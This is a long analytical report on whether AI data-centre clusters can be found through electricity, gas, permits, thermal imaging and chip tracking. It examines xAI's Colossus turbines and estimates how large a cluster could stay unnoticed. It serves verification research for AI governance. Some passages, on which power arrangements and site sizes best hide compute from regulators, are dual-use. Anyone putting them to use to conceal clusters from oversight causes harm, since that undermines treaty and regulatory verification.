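The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said only 15 of them were running. An ordinary photograph couldn't confirm this, because an idle turbine can look much like a working one. SELC therefore arranged another flight with a thermal camera, and on 24 April it published images of more than 30 turbines in operation. At the average turbine size, this doubled the estimate of running capacity from about 180 MW to about 360 MW. The images didn't show how much power each turbine was producing, and a hot turbine may be well below full output.

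On 17 June SELC gave notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue. xAI then removed the extra turbines, and on 2 July the county approved a permit for the other 15. Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits* quotes a Chamber of Commerce official still saying that only 15 turbines were operational. That may have been true by July, although the thermal images had contradicted the same claim in April.

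### What a satellite image added

The Federation of American Scientists examined a satellite image of Colossus 1, taken on 19 October 2025, to see what an analyst could identify. Gas turbines have cylindrical exhaust stacks and square air inlets, and they usually stand in rows facing the same way. Backup generators look more like small shipping containers. The image showed 12 turbines, within the county's limit of 15.

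The satellite image also showed three substations. MLGW had already published the capacities of two, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the larger one, so the Federation inferred that it was also 150 MW. This matched MLGW's plan for a second supply, but it is weak evidence for the method because MLGW had announced the plan months before the image was taken. A substation's size also indicates how much power a site might draw once the utility connects it, and TVA's approval was still pending in May.

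The estimate from the cooling equipment, based on Epoch AI's model, was much rougher, at 200 to 500 MW. That range is too wide to show whether the site needed its turbines, because a 300 MW grid supply would fully cover a 200 MW site but leave a 500 MW site 200 MW short.

The images mainly contradicted official accounts of the turbines at Colossus, while at Ajman, the Federation's other site, they contradicted Khazna's announcements about construction. Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork appeared to be nearing completion only in August. The company originally promised the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, then said the first phase would finish in December 2026.

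The Federation's account of the Colossus permits is less reliable. The Federation says xAI was offered permits for 15 turbines in 2024, but the county had no permits on file that August and xAI didn't apply until the following January. The Federation also took the 12 turbines in the October image as evidence that xAI had changed its behaviour, but the image supports that only for Colossus 1. During the same months, xAI was installing turbines without permits just across the state line.

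### Colossus 2 and the power plant in Mississippi

The Chamber announced a second Memphis site, on Tulane Road, in March 2025. MLGW reported in May that the site was using no significant amount of electricity. xAI had initially requested 260 MW, which MLGW hadn't studied, and the two had since discussed anything from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. Epoch AI now estimates the site's IT power at about 1.2 GW, so the correspondence was a much better guide to its growth than meter readings, which would have given no sign of it.

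On 16 July 2025 an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former Duke power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data centre. The new turbines would not have appeared in Shelby County's air permits, because Southaven is under the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ).

According to the NAACP's later lawsuit, xAI installed the turbines between 1 August and 18 December. SELC says the first public sign of them came in November, when neighbours began complaining about the noise.

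In late January 2026 the news organisation Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports 27 turbines on site, 15 of them running. Public records that Floodlight obtained show that 18 had been in use since at least November.

The lawsuit gives the 27 turbines a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. At that average size, 15 turbines would produce at most about 275 MW. An observer who assumed all 27 were running at full power would have overestimated the plant's output that day by at least 80%.

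The count kept rising:

| Date in 2026 | Turbines | Record |
|---|---|---|
| January | 27 at Southaven | Drone footage and xAI's own figure |
| May | 33 at Southaven | NAACP request for an injunction |
| 14 July | 59, most of them at Southaven | Emails between regulators and xAI's representatives, obtained by Reuters |
| 30 July | 69 at Southaven | SpaceXAI's statement on an agreement with MDEQ |

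Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, compares the July total of 59 turbines with the 27 that xAI acknowledged in January. Floodlight also counted 27 in January, so xAI's figure appears to have been right at the time. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* describes six more that had arrived by May. Much of the difference between 27 and 59 may therefore be turbines that xAI added after January without announcing them.

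Even an exact count leaves the plant's capacity uncertain. The 69 turbines could supply about 830 MW if they averaged 12 MW, like those at Colossus 1, or nearly 1,270 MW if they averaged about 18 MW, like the first 27 in Southaven.

The newer turbines are larger still. TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines* reports that xAI has installed eight converted aircraft engines of up to 50 MW each. Together they could supply up to 400 MW, almost as much as all 35 turbines in the April 2025 photographs, so an observer estimating capacity has to identify the turbine models as well as count the turbines.

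Satellites can also detect the turbines' emissions. Myers (2026), in *Study: Southaven Power Plant Emissions 19 Times Permit Level*, summarises research that used NASA satellite data to estimate that, since February, the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions had averaged about 19 times the level anticipated in its permit. Emissions per megawatt-hour depend heavily on the turbine and its pollution controls, so a plant with poor controls could emit as much as a much larger, clean one. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that the plant generated 19 times as much electricity as expected.

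### Whether temporary turbines need permits

xAI has argued throughout that it didn't need permits for the turbines. In Memphis, officials said an exemption allowed them to run for up to 364 days, as Fortune (2025) reported. SELC replied that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, has no such exemption for turbines that large. It also said thermal satellite images had detected heat from them in June 2024, so a 364-day period would have run out by the time the county issued its permit.

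Mississippi made a different argument. MDEQ classed the turbines as mobile because they stood on trailers, and it considered their use temporary. It had written in July 2025 that it understood each turbine would stay on a flatbed trailer, so the state knew about the plan roughly four months before neighbours' complaints made the turbines publicly known.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that even portable or temporary turbines needed permits. MDEQ replied that the rule left such decisions to the states and did not change MDEQ's own. The NAACP sued on 14 April, and on 6 May it asked the court for an injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued.

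The US Justice Department joined the case in June and asked the court to dismiss it. The department argued that permitting was Mississippi's responsibility and that the turbines were a matter of national security, because federal agencies, including the Pentagon, rely on AI tools. Judge Debra Brown denied the department's request on 19 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan.

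The NAACP's figures for capacity and emissions are still allegations, and the judge had not ruled on the injunction by early November. MDEQ said the October ruling didn't bind it because it wasn't a party to the case (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). On 30 November the federal government asked the court for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

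SpaceXAI is replacing the temporary turbines with a permanent plant. It applied for 41 permanent turbines in January 2026, and MDEQ approved them on 10 March. The state permit board upheld that decision after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). According to Campbell (2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*), the new plant's capacity is 1.2 GW, and SpaceXAI will remove the temporary turbines between August 2026 and July 2027. Until then, both kinds of turbine may be running, and an observer could easily miss some or count them twice.

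The permit exemption also meant that no air permit recorded the number and size of the temporary turbines. The January application didn't cover them either, because it was for a separate plant. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* distinguishes the 41 turbines in that application from the ones already running.

### How much the utility's records missed

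The table compares grid supply with turbine capacity at three points in time. The December figures assume that TVA approved the second 150 MW and that the 15 permitted turbines at Colossus 1 were of average size.

| Site and date | Grid supply | Turbine capacity | Grid share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, spring 2025 | 150 MW | 422 MW | 26% |
| Colossus 1, December 2025 | 300 MW | about 180 MW | 62% |
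| Colossus 2, April 2026 | apparently none | at least 495 MW | about 0% |

In spring 2025, an observer with only MLGW's electricity records would have seen about a quarter of the 572 MW available to Colossus 1. The site probably used well below that total, so the observer's error would have been smaller than that share suggests.

The number of chips gives a better estimate. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 chips. If each needed as much power as an H100, the site would have averaged roughly 210 to 325 MW, using the same ranges for PUE and utilisation as before. A meter reading of 150 MW would have been 29% to 54% too low, and a chip estimate based on it would have been only 92,000 to 143,000 H100s. The error would have been larger if some of the chips were newer models that draw more power, or if the site was taking less than its full 150 MW from the grid.

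A few months earlier, the records would have been almost useless, because until the new substation opened the grid could supply only 8 MW, or 50 MW if MLGW had finished the planned upgrade. Even 50 MW is less than half the average power a site with 100,000 H100s would use.

By December 2025, the utility's records should have given a more accurate measure of Colossus 1's electricity use because the grid could supply more of it, although the site still had its turbines. Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power implies a peak demand of about 410 to 475 MW. A 300 MW grid supply would have covered 63% to 74% of that peak and could have met most or all of the average demand.

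The utility meter at Colossus 2 may have recorded no electricity use. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* describes the site as running independently of the grid. This description comes from a journalist rather than a utility's data, but it is compatible with the site's estimated demand. Epoch AI's timeline lists 490 MW of IT power at the site in April 2026, which implies an average demand of roughly 350 to 550 MW. The 27 turbines could have supplied most or all of that.

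If MLGW was supplying the 260 MW that xAI first requested, and the turbines were running at full power, the meter would have shown about a third of the total. The possible error at Colossus 2 therefore depends heavily on the grid supply, which is unclear from the public record. Representative Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat on energy policy, wrote to Elon Musk on 28 July 2026 asking for figures on the turbines and power use at both sites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026).

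### Speed and secrecy

xAI installed the turbines to get power quickly. At Colossus 1, eleven months passed between the announcement of the site and MLGW's confirmation that it was receiving 150 MW. The turbines let xAI start its servers in the meantime. At Colossus 2, MLGW was still waiting for a final power request in May 2025 and couldn't begin its study without one. The turbines in Southaven were running by November.

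No source shows that xAI used the turbines to hide how much computing it had. The company promoted Colossus 1 as the world's largest supercomputer, and Musk has often posted about the number of chips at both sites. SpaceX also listed the processors at Colossus 2 in its share prospectus.

Other parts of the project were also secretive. Local officials negotiated with xAI in private for months, and Justin Pearson, a state representative who opposed the turbines, said some had signed non-disclosure agreements. The Southaven plant was largely out of public view. The Chamber of Commerce defended confidentiality as a normal part of economic development, while campaigners saw it as a way to keep residents from objecting to the pollution. Neither explanation requires a plan to hide computing, so an observer shouldn't treat on-site generation, or even an unpermitted turbine, as evidence of one.

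The case is therefore a poor test of deliberate concealment, but it shows that a site's electricity records can be badly wrong even when nobody is trying to mislead their readers. Outsiders also took months to correct them. The first full aerial count at Colossus 1 came about ten months after the first turbines arrived. In Southaven, neighbours noticed the noise about three months after installation began, and the thermal footage came nearly three months after that.

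Those delays are hard to apply to an undeclared cluster. Everyone involved already knew where Colossus was, so the photographs tested whether people could estimate the size of a known site rather than find an unknown one. Campaigners also had strong reasons to keep looking, and had access to aircraft, thermal cameras and public-records laws. A hidden site might not attract that attention, but a government searching for one wouldn't have to wait for neighbours to complain. Mississippi's regulator had been in contact with xAI about the turbines before the first one arrived.

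## Judging what on-site generation hides and what it exposes

The turbines at Memphis and Southaven kept much of xAI's demand off the utility's meter, but outsiders could count the exhaust stacks and look for permits. Whether on-site generation helps or hinders an observer at other sites depends first on how the generators are connected to the grid, if at all.

### Three arrangements

A site can run its own generators alongside a grid connection, as Colossus 1 does, run entirely off the grid, or take power directly from an existing power station. Regulators call the last type of load "co-located", which FERC (2025) defines as customer load that physically connects to a generating unit on the generator's side of the point of interconnection.

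| Record | Generators plus a grid connection | Fully separate from the grid | Beside an existing power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Exists, but may cover only part of the load | None, unless the developer applied earlier or plans to connect later | The station's amended connection agreement takes its place |
| Metered demand | Only what the grid supplies | None | Little or none, but the station delivers less to the grid |
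| Power swings on the grid | Mostly remain | None | Mostly remain |
| Fuel and air-pollution records | New ones, for part of the load | New ones, for the whole load | Often nothing new |

When the grid supplies only part of a site's power, the meter understates the average load but may still register most of the power swing. The example cluster from earlier sections draws 130 MW while computing, 91 MW during pauses and 122 MW on average. If its turbines supply a steady 100 MW, the meter averages only 22 MW. But turbines are too slow to follow a one-second cycle, so the grid has to absorb most of the 39 MW swing. The meter reading would swing between 30 MW and −9 MW, with the site briefly exporting power to the grid. An inspector would very likely notice a swing larger than the average metered load. The swing would not appear at the meter if batteries smoothed it or the turbines fed separate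 buildings.

A site fully separate from the grid has no utility meter, but it may still have a connection request on file, because developers often file one to learn how long they would wait. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Vantage site in Virginia that has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025. The utility had told Vantage that a connection would take many years, and Vantage still plans to connect eventually.

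When a data centre draws power directly from an existing power station beside it, its demand appears to the grid as a drop in supply. If a 2,500 MW station starts sending 300 MW to the data centre, it can deliver only 2,200 MW to the grid. The grid operator can measure the difference, although the public usually can't.

### How common on-site generation has become

In early 2026, the market research firm Cleanview published its first count, *Bypassing the Grid*, which lists 46 US data centres that planned to build their own power. Their combined capacity was 56 GW, about 30% of all planned US data-centre capacity. Developers announced 90% of these projects in 2025. By August, the total had risen to 97 GW at about 60 sites, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026)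 gives more than 100 plants and 115 GW as of October.

These totals aren't fully comparable because the 56 GW is the capacity of the data centres, while the later figures count generators, some of which are spares. Another research firm, BloombergNEF, tracks 165 GW of proposed gas generation alongside US data centres and 181 GW worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). BloombergNEF's count may include plants that would also supply the grid.

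Only 4.9 GW (4%) of Cleanview's 115 GW was operating by late November, with another 15.8 GW (14%) under construction. Even so, construction has outpaced Cleanview's forecast. In June it counted 2 GW at four sites, mostly xAI's, and expected 3 GW by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. The operating total has nearly reached the bottom of the 2027 range a year early.

Developers build on-site plants mainly to start sooner. Cleanview says a grid connection can take as long as seven years, while an AI data centre can earn $10–12 billion per gigawatt. *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026) also attributes this to the wait for connections, although it argues against building gas plants to avoid it. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that offer 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029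 because they can't get the transformers and switchgear.

They forecast that on-site power will supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. Their firm sells research on this market, so the forecast deserves some caution. But even if only a quarter of new sites generate their own power, a search that relies on utility records will miss a lot of new load.

### The gas plant at Abilene

The Stargate site in Abilene has both a grid connection and a gas plant. Its developer, Crusoe, applied in January 2025 for a permit covering ten gas turbines totaling 360.5 MW. According to Data Center Dynamics, the application described the power as "onsite only". Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* used satellite images to date the construction work from December 2024 to January 2026.

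Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reports that before the January application, the developers had already obtained minor air permits in 2024, which Texas grants without public notice. An observer who waited for a notice would have missed them, but someone searching the agency's files by address might have found them.

The turbines' size is much clearer than their use. According to the application, they would provide "primary and backup power", but Crusoe told Floodlight they were only for backup. The permits allow them to run continuously. Floodlight's thermal footage from late March 2026 shows one of the ten running, but this doesn't establish that they provide primary power, because operators also run backup turbines to test them.

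Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building implies a peak of about 1,176 MW for all eight buildings. If every turbine ran at full output, the grid would supply about 816 MW of that. The meter could therefore understate the site's peak by between 0% and 31%, depending on which description of the turbines is right.

The plant may also grow. Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova, totaling nearly 1 GW. Cleanview infers that most or all could be for Abilene because the total would match the site's planned size, but the orders don't include a location. Floodlight found better evidence of expansion in a later permit application for 41 more turbines at the site.

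### Talen and the rules on co-located load

The Susquehanna nuclear power station in Pennsylvania became the test case for data centres beside existing power stations. In March 2024 its owner, Talen Energy, announced the sale of the neighbouring data-centre campus to Amazon for about $650 million. An amended connection agreement filed in June would have let the station directly serve a load of 480 MW, up from 300 MW. FERC rejected the amendment on 1 November 2024 because PJM hadn't shown that its non-standard terms were necessary, according to Mondaq.

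The public case disclosed the site's location, its new owner and the size of the proposed increase, which is more than most ordinary connection requests disclose. PJM's market monitor called it an "illusion" that such a load could be fully isolated from the grid, which supports the view that its power swings would still reach the network.

FERC accepted the principle of co-located load in December 2025 and told PJM to write rules for it. Its follow-up order of 18 June 2026, which National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) summarises, would create several useful records:

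- A station owner who wants to serve a co-located load under an existing connection agreement must publicly notify PJM and name the customer that will take transmission service for it. That customer may be a utility or power supplier rather than the company using the chips.
- PJM has to study the effects on the grid before the station can start serving the load.
- PJM must propose metering and live-data requirements, so that it can monitor how much the load takes from the transmission system.
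- PJM will publish an annual report on the new services, though FERC's suggested contents are mostly totals for each zone.

The new rules also let a data centre reserve less transmission service than its total demand. Mondaq gives the example of a 500 MW data centre with 450 MW of its own generation, which could reserve only 50 MW of firm transmission service. An observer who mistook that reservation for the site's demand would underestimate the demand by a factor of ten. But PJM will charge for some grid services on gross demand, which includes the power the site supplies to itself, so somebody will have to measure or declare the full 500 MW. An inspector should ask for that figure.

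PJM's older rules let network customers subtract any amount of self-supplied load at one location when calculating transmission charges. FERC approved a limit of 50 MW, with exceptions for some plants that also supply industrial heat and for contracts in place by 18 December 2025. Two similar sites in PJM could therefore have very different billing records for several years.

A station owner can avoid naming a transmission customer by disconnecting the generator from PJM and supplying the data centre off-grid. That would remove the data centre from PJM's demand records, but the loss of an existing power station would be obvious to PJM and probably to everyone who trades power there.

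Most of the new services aren't available yet. PJM proposed to start them in June 2029, and FERC urged it to consider an earlier date. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC turned down a separate proposal to curtail loads that lack matching new generation, partly because it intruded on the states' authority. In November PJM proposed to study large loads and new generators together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. If FERC agrees, a data centre and the power station meant to serve it may appear in the same study.

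### Fuel for 300 MW

A gas plant's heat rate is the amount of fuel energy it needs to produce one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. The usual American unit is the British thermal unit (Btu). At 9,500 Btu per kWh, a reasonable assumption for turbines of the kind that many data centres install, a steady 300 MW requires:

gas per day = 300,000 kW × 24 hours × 9,500 Btu per kWh ÷ 1,037 Btu per cubic foot ≈ 66 million cubic feet

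That much gas needs a pipeline. A road tanker of liquefied gas carries the equivalent of roughly 0.9 million cubic feet, so supplying the site by road would take about 70 deliveries a day.

An observer who knows the gas flow can estimate the plant's power output, but the estimate depends on how efficient the equipment is. The same 66 million cubic feet would give about 260 MW from an inefficient plant at 11,000 Btu per kWh, or 440 MW from a very efficient one at 6,500 Btu per kWh. Identifying the turbine model narrows the range considerably.

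Gas records can be more open than electricity records. Interstate pipelines in the United States must post the volume they schedule for each delivery point every day. If a data centre has its own delivery point on such a pipeline, an outsider may be able to track its daily fuel use, which is rarely possible with a utility's electricity meter. The site's volume is harder to isolate if a local gas company serves it along with other customers. Pipelines that operate within one state, as many do in Texas, generally don't have the same duty to publish.

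Pipeline applications can also reveal a project. Cleanview reports that New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied a planned 2.45 GW gas plant for another Stargate site. Without the gas, the developers are likely to miss their 2027 start target. A pipeline's route and capacity can therefore help an observer judge where a cluster will be and whether its announced start date is realistic.

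### Permits, orders and noise

GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, which is due to start without any grid connection, is the best example of what air permits can reveal. The state approved its August 2025 air-permit application in January 2026. The application lists 35 turbines with a maximum combined capacity of 7.65 GW and a nominal output of 5 GW to the data centre. The public could therefore find the site and its approximate size long before construction.

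The customer took longer to identify. In August 2026 Amazon filed three state construction permits for data-centre buildings in the area. Cleanview then found a satellite image showing cleared land at the location in the air permit (Thomas, 2026, *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*). Amazon confirmed that it had bought the site, which an observer relying on grid records would not have found.

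A permit sets the most a plant may emit, and the plant will probably emit less. The GW Ranch permit allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. At a typical 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu of gas, that is roughly what the plant's 7.65 GW of generators would emit running at full power all year. Sizing the cluster from the permit limit would therefore give a figure about 50% above the nominal 5 GW.

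Reports of actual emissions would be more informative, but an on-site plant may not have to file the hourly reports that Choi used to study grid power stations, because that federal reporting system is mainly for plants that sell electricity. Satellite measurements of pollution, like those at Southaven, are only a rough substitute.

A permit also doesn't prove that anyone is building. E&E News' *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play* reports that Texas approved 93 turbines, with more than 5 GW of capacity, for a Fermi America project outside Amarillo. Fermi says on its website the project is under construction, but the company had no tenant, so Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable work for months.

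Turbine orders are better evidence of a serious project, since the buyer has usually committed money. Cleanview found specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of the projects in its first report. But an order may give the capacity without the location, as Crusoe's purchases show, so an observer needs to pair it with a permit or an image. Local tax documents can also help. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* found gas turbines and batteries in amended tax filings for another Crusoe project, although the new filings left out other details.

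Noise helps reveal on-site generation only where someone is close enough to hear it. In Virginia, people living a few hundred feet from the Vantage turbines compare the sound to jet engines. In sparsely populated West Texas, a much larger plant might prompt no complaints.

### Heat from the generators and the chips

A site that uses 300 MW has to get rid of about 300 MW of heat, wherever its power comes from. A site with its own generators therefore still needs the outdoor cooling equipment that Epoch AI uses to estimate the size of clusters.

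Gas generation adds a second source of heat. One kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, so a plant that burns 9,500 Btu of gas to generate it converts 36% of the fuel's energy into electricity. To supply 300 MW, the plant burns 835 MW of fuel and releases the other 535 MW as waste heat, mostly through the exhaust. The data centre turns its 300 MW into heat as well, so the site releases nearly three times as much heat as one that takes its power from the grid. Turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air leaving a chiller, which makes it easier to detect with a thermal camera.

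Satellites can detect some of this heat. In January 2026 the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports SatVu's claim that the image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are active and which are dormant. Thermal images could therefore help determine whether completed buildings are in use, which ordinary images leave unclear.

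The evidence is still limited. SatVu was promoting its own product, and Lagonsin reports no independent check against the mine's electricity records. At 3.5-metre resolution, a fan like those on the Omaha cooling towers would be less than two pixels wide, so the image is better for comparing groups of equipment than individual units. Free thermal images from the Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 metres, so one pixel can cover an entire turbine yard.

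A thermal image also records surface temperatures at only one moment, and converting them to megawatts requires assumptions about the weather, the equipment and the airflow. Clouds can block the view altogether. SatVu says a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, which would be often enough to notice some shutdowns and daily cycles but far too infrequent to record the rapid power swings of a training job.

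### Nuclear, fuel cells and solar

Other power sources would leave different traces. The table uses rough assumptions for a steady 300 MW: a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh for fuel cells, and solar panels that average 25% of their capacity and need 2.5 hectares per megawatt.

| Source | Fuel | Exhaust and noise | What remains easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 66 million cubic feet a day | Hot exhaust, air pollution and loud machinery | Pipeline, permits, turbines and stacks |
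| Gas fuel cells | 49 million cubic feet a day | Much less noise and nitrogen oxide | Pipeline and rows of fuel-cell units |
| Nuclear reactor | Small deliveries, often a year or more apart | No combustion exhaust | The station, its licences and its cooling system |
| Solar with batteries | None | Almost none | About 30 square kilometres of panels, plus batteries |

Fuel cells weaken the most traces without needing a very large site. They produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so an observer would have less noise and pollution to detect. The site would still need about three-quarters as much gas as one with turbines.

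Nuclear power needs no gas supply, but a new reactor takes years to license and build. In practice, a developer who wants nuclear power soon has to use an existing station, whose location and capacity are already public.

Solar power has no fuel supply to trace, but it is the easiest on-site source to see from above. The 300 MW site would need about 1,200 MW of panels and more than 4 GWh of batteries to get through a 14-hour night, with extra for cloudy days. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that renewables have played an extremely limited role in on-site supply, and these requirements help explain why. The 750 MW of solar planned for GW Ranch would average only about 190 MW, less than 4% of the gas plant's nominal output.

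### Whether on-site power makes concealment straightforward

A cluster of several hundred megawatts in the United States is probably not easy to hide, even without a grid connection. It doesn't appear in demand forecasts, utility bills or PMU recordings, but the developer still needs a pipeline, air permits, dozens of generators and a very large cooling system. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* mentions a plant, one of the largest of its kind in the country, that recently began operating with almost no media attention. Cleanview still had it in its database, which draws on permits, company filings, site plans and satellite images.

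A government hiding a cluster on its own territory could keep the permits, pipeline plans and equipment orders secret, leaving foreign observers with satellite images, intelligence and whatever access a treaty gives them. But it could probably withhold its utility records too, so on-site generation takes away little that foreign observers could have relied on. It hides more from a domestic regulator who can read utility meters but doesn't routinely see gas or pollution records.

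On-site generation is easier to hide at smaller sites. At the same heat rate, a 1 GW site needs about 220 million cubic feet of gas a day, while a 10 MW site needs 2.2 million, which an industrial gas connection might supply. A 10 MW site could also run on a few engines like those some factories already have, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that its cooling towers would still look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW site could use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets.

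On-site power also does less to hide a small site, because a 1 MW grid connection is already unremarkable. Generators running day and night would add noise, exhaust and fuel deliveries to a building that might otherwise attract no attention. On-site power probably hides the most at sites of tens of megawatts up to perhaps 100 MW, where the load would stand out in a local utility's records but the gas plant could pass for an ordinary industrial one. At these sites, checking whether the gas use fits the declared business may reveal more than looking for turbines.

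## Estimating how large a cluster could stay unnoticed

A cluster of several hundred megawatts leaves plenty of evidence for an observer to find, even without a grid connection. Researchers who study how governments could verify an AI treaty disagree about how small a cluster must be to go unnoticed, and about whether electricity is the right thing to search for.

### Power among the other ways to search

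In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring as one of ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres or training runs. They group it with satellite images and whistleblowers as methods a government can use without the other side's consent. The government could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. As a precedent, they cite economists who check China's reported growth against its electricity use. The parallel is loose because the economists use national totals, in which a single cluster would be too small to notice. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse measurements to catch only large violations.

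*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats power data as a way to decide where to send inspectors, who could visit a facility that appears to use an abnormal amount of power. The draft also argues that countries could share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. This seems right for records that a utility hands over, but not for records that a spy has stolen. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a government may keep quiet about a violation because revealing the evidence could expose how the government got it.

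Scher and Thiergart are more sceptical because they calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data centre. They would rather track the chips. More than 80% of data-centre electricity went to non-AI work when they wrote, so a search by power would send inspectors to many buildings with no AI chips, some of them running classified government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so inspectors could start counting at a small number of sites. But tracking doesn't locate chips sold before it began, so they recommend watching data-centre construction as well. They think that may be enough for domestic regulation, where the developer is less likely to have a government's help.

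Baker and colleagues also build their scheme around chips, partly because electricity has so many other uses. They propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer has to include a way to find undeclared clusters, because a violator needs to get past only the weakest check. The scheme uses power sensors mainly inside declared data centres, where they help inspectors account for the chips' time. It uses satellite images and public records as supplements.

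None of these researchers would rely on power alone. How much a power search adds depends heavily on the size of the cluster.

### Detection by cluster size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the cluster size below which each search method stops working. They assume that one H100-equivalent needs about 1 kW. This is close to the IT power per H100-equivalent at the largest sites on Epoch AI's list, but it will become too high as chips improve.

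| H100-equivalents | Steady load | Ordinary facilities with similar loads | Prospects if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Smelters, chip factories and the largest cryptocurrency mines | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 data centres worldwide, plus mines, paper mills and large hospital or university campuses | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325–30,000 data centres, plus hotels, supermarkets and cold stores | Much harder |
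| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 data centres, plus many other businesses | No distinctive sign outside the building |

The data-centre counts come from Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates and include all sites above each size. Pilz and Heim published ranges for 10 MW and 0.1 MW. They had 70% confidence in the 10 MW range but warned that the 10 MW count was probably too low. Koopmanschap and Barten inferred the 1 MW range from the other two. Strictly, the lower end of the 1 MW range should be 335, because the number of sites above 10 MW could be that low.

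They also write that the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers and that a steady 100 kW load would blend in among them. The number that draw 100 kW around the clock must be much smaller, because two million of them would use about 1,750 TWh a year, roughly 40% of the country's electricity. Even so, an observer would have to sort through tens of thousands of data centres of that size.

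The 10 MW boundary rests on less evidence than the table suggests. It comes mostly from one test on satellite images, in which a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to fix the boundary precisely, and success on a sample doesn't show how many false alarms the classifier would raise across a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

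Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a change near 10 MW, though. Large cooling towers become economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower of any kind. A 10,000-chip cluster fits in about a ninth of that floor area. A 100-chip cluster fits in a shipping container and can use the kind of packaged air conditioner found on 43% of commercial buildings.

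Deliberate concealment makes detection harder in all of these cases. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could completely rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. They try to use chip records to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

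A million chips is a weak limit, since a cluster of that size would draw about 1 GW. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings. Its later figure is 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, which still leaves more than half without a known location.

### How many false leads a power search produces

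A search of utility records can detect nearly every cluster and still be of little use if it also flags hundreds of ordinary businesses. The following example shows why. **All of its starting figures are invented.**

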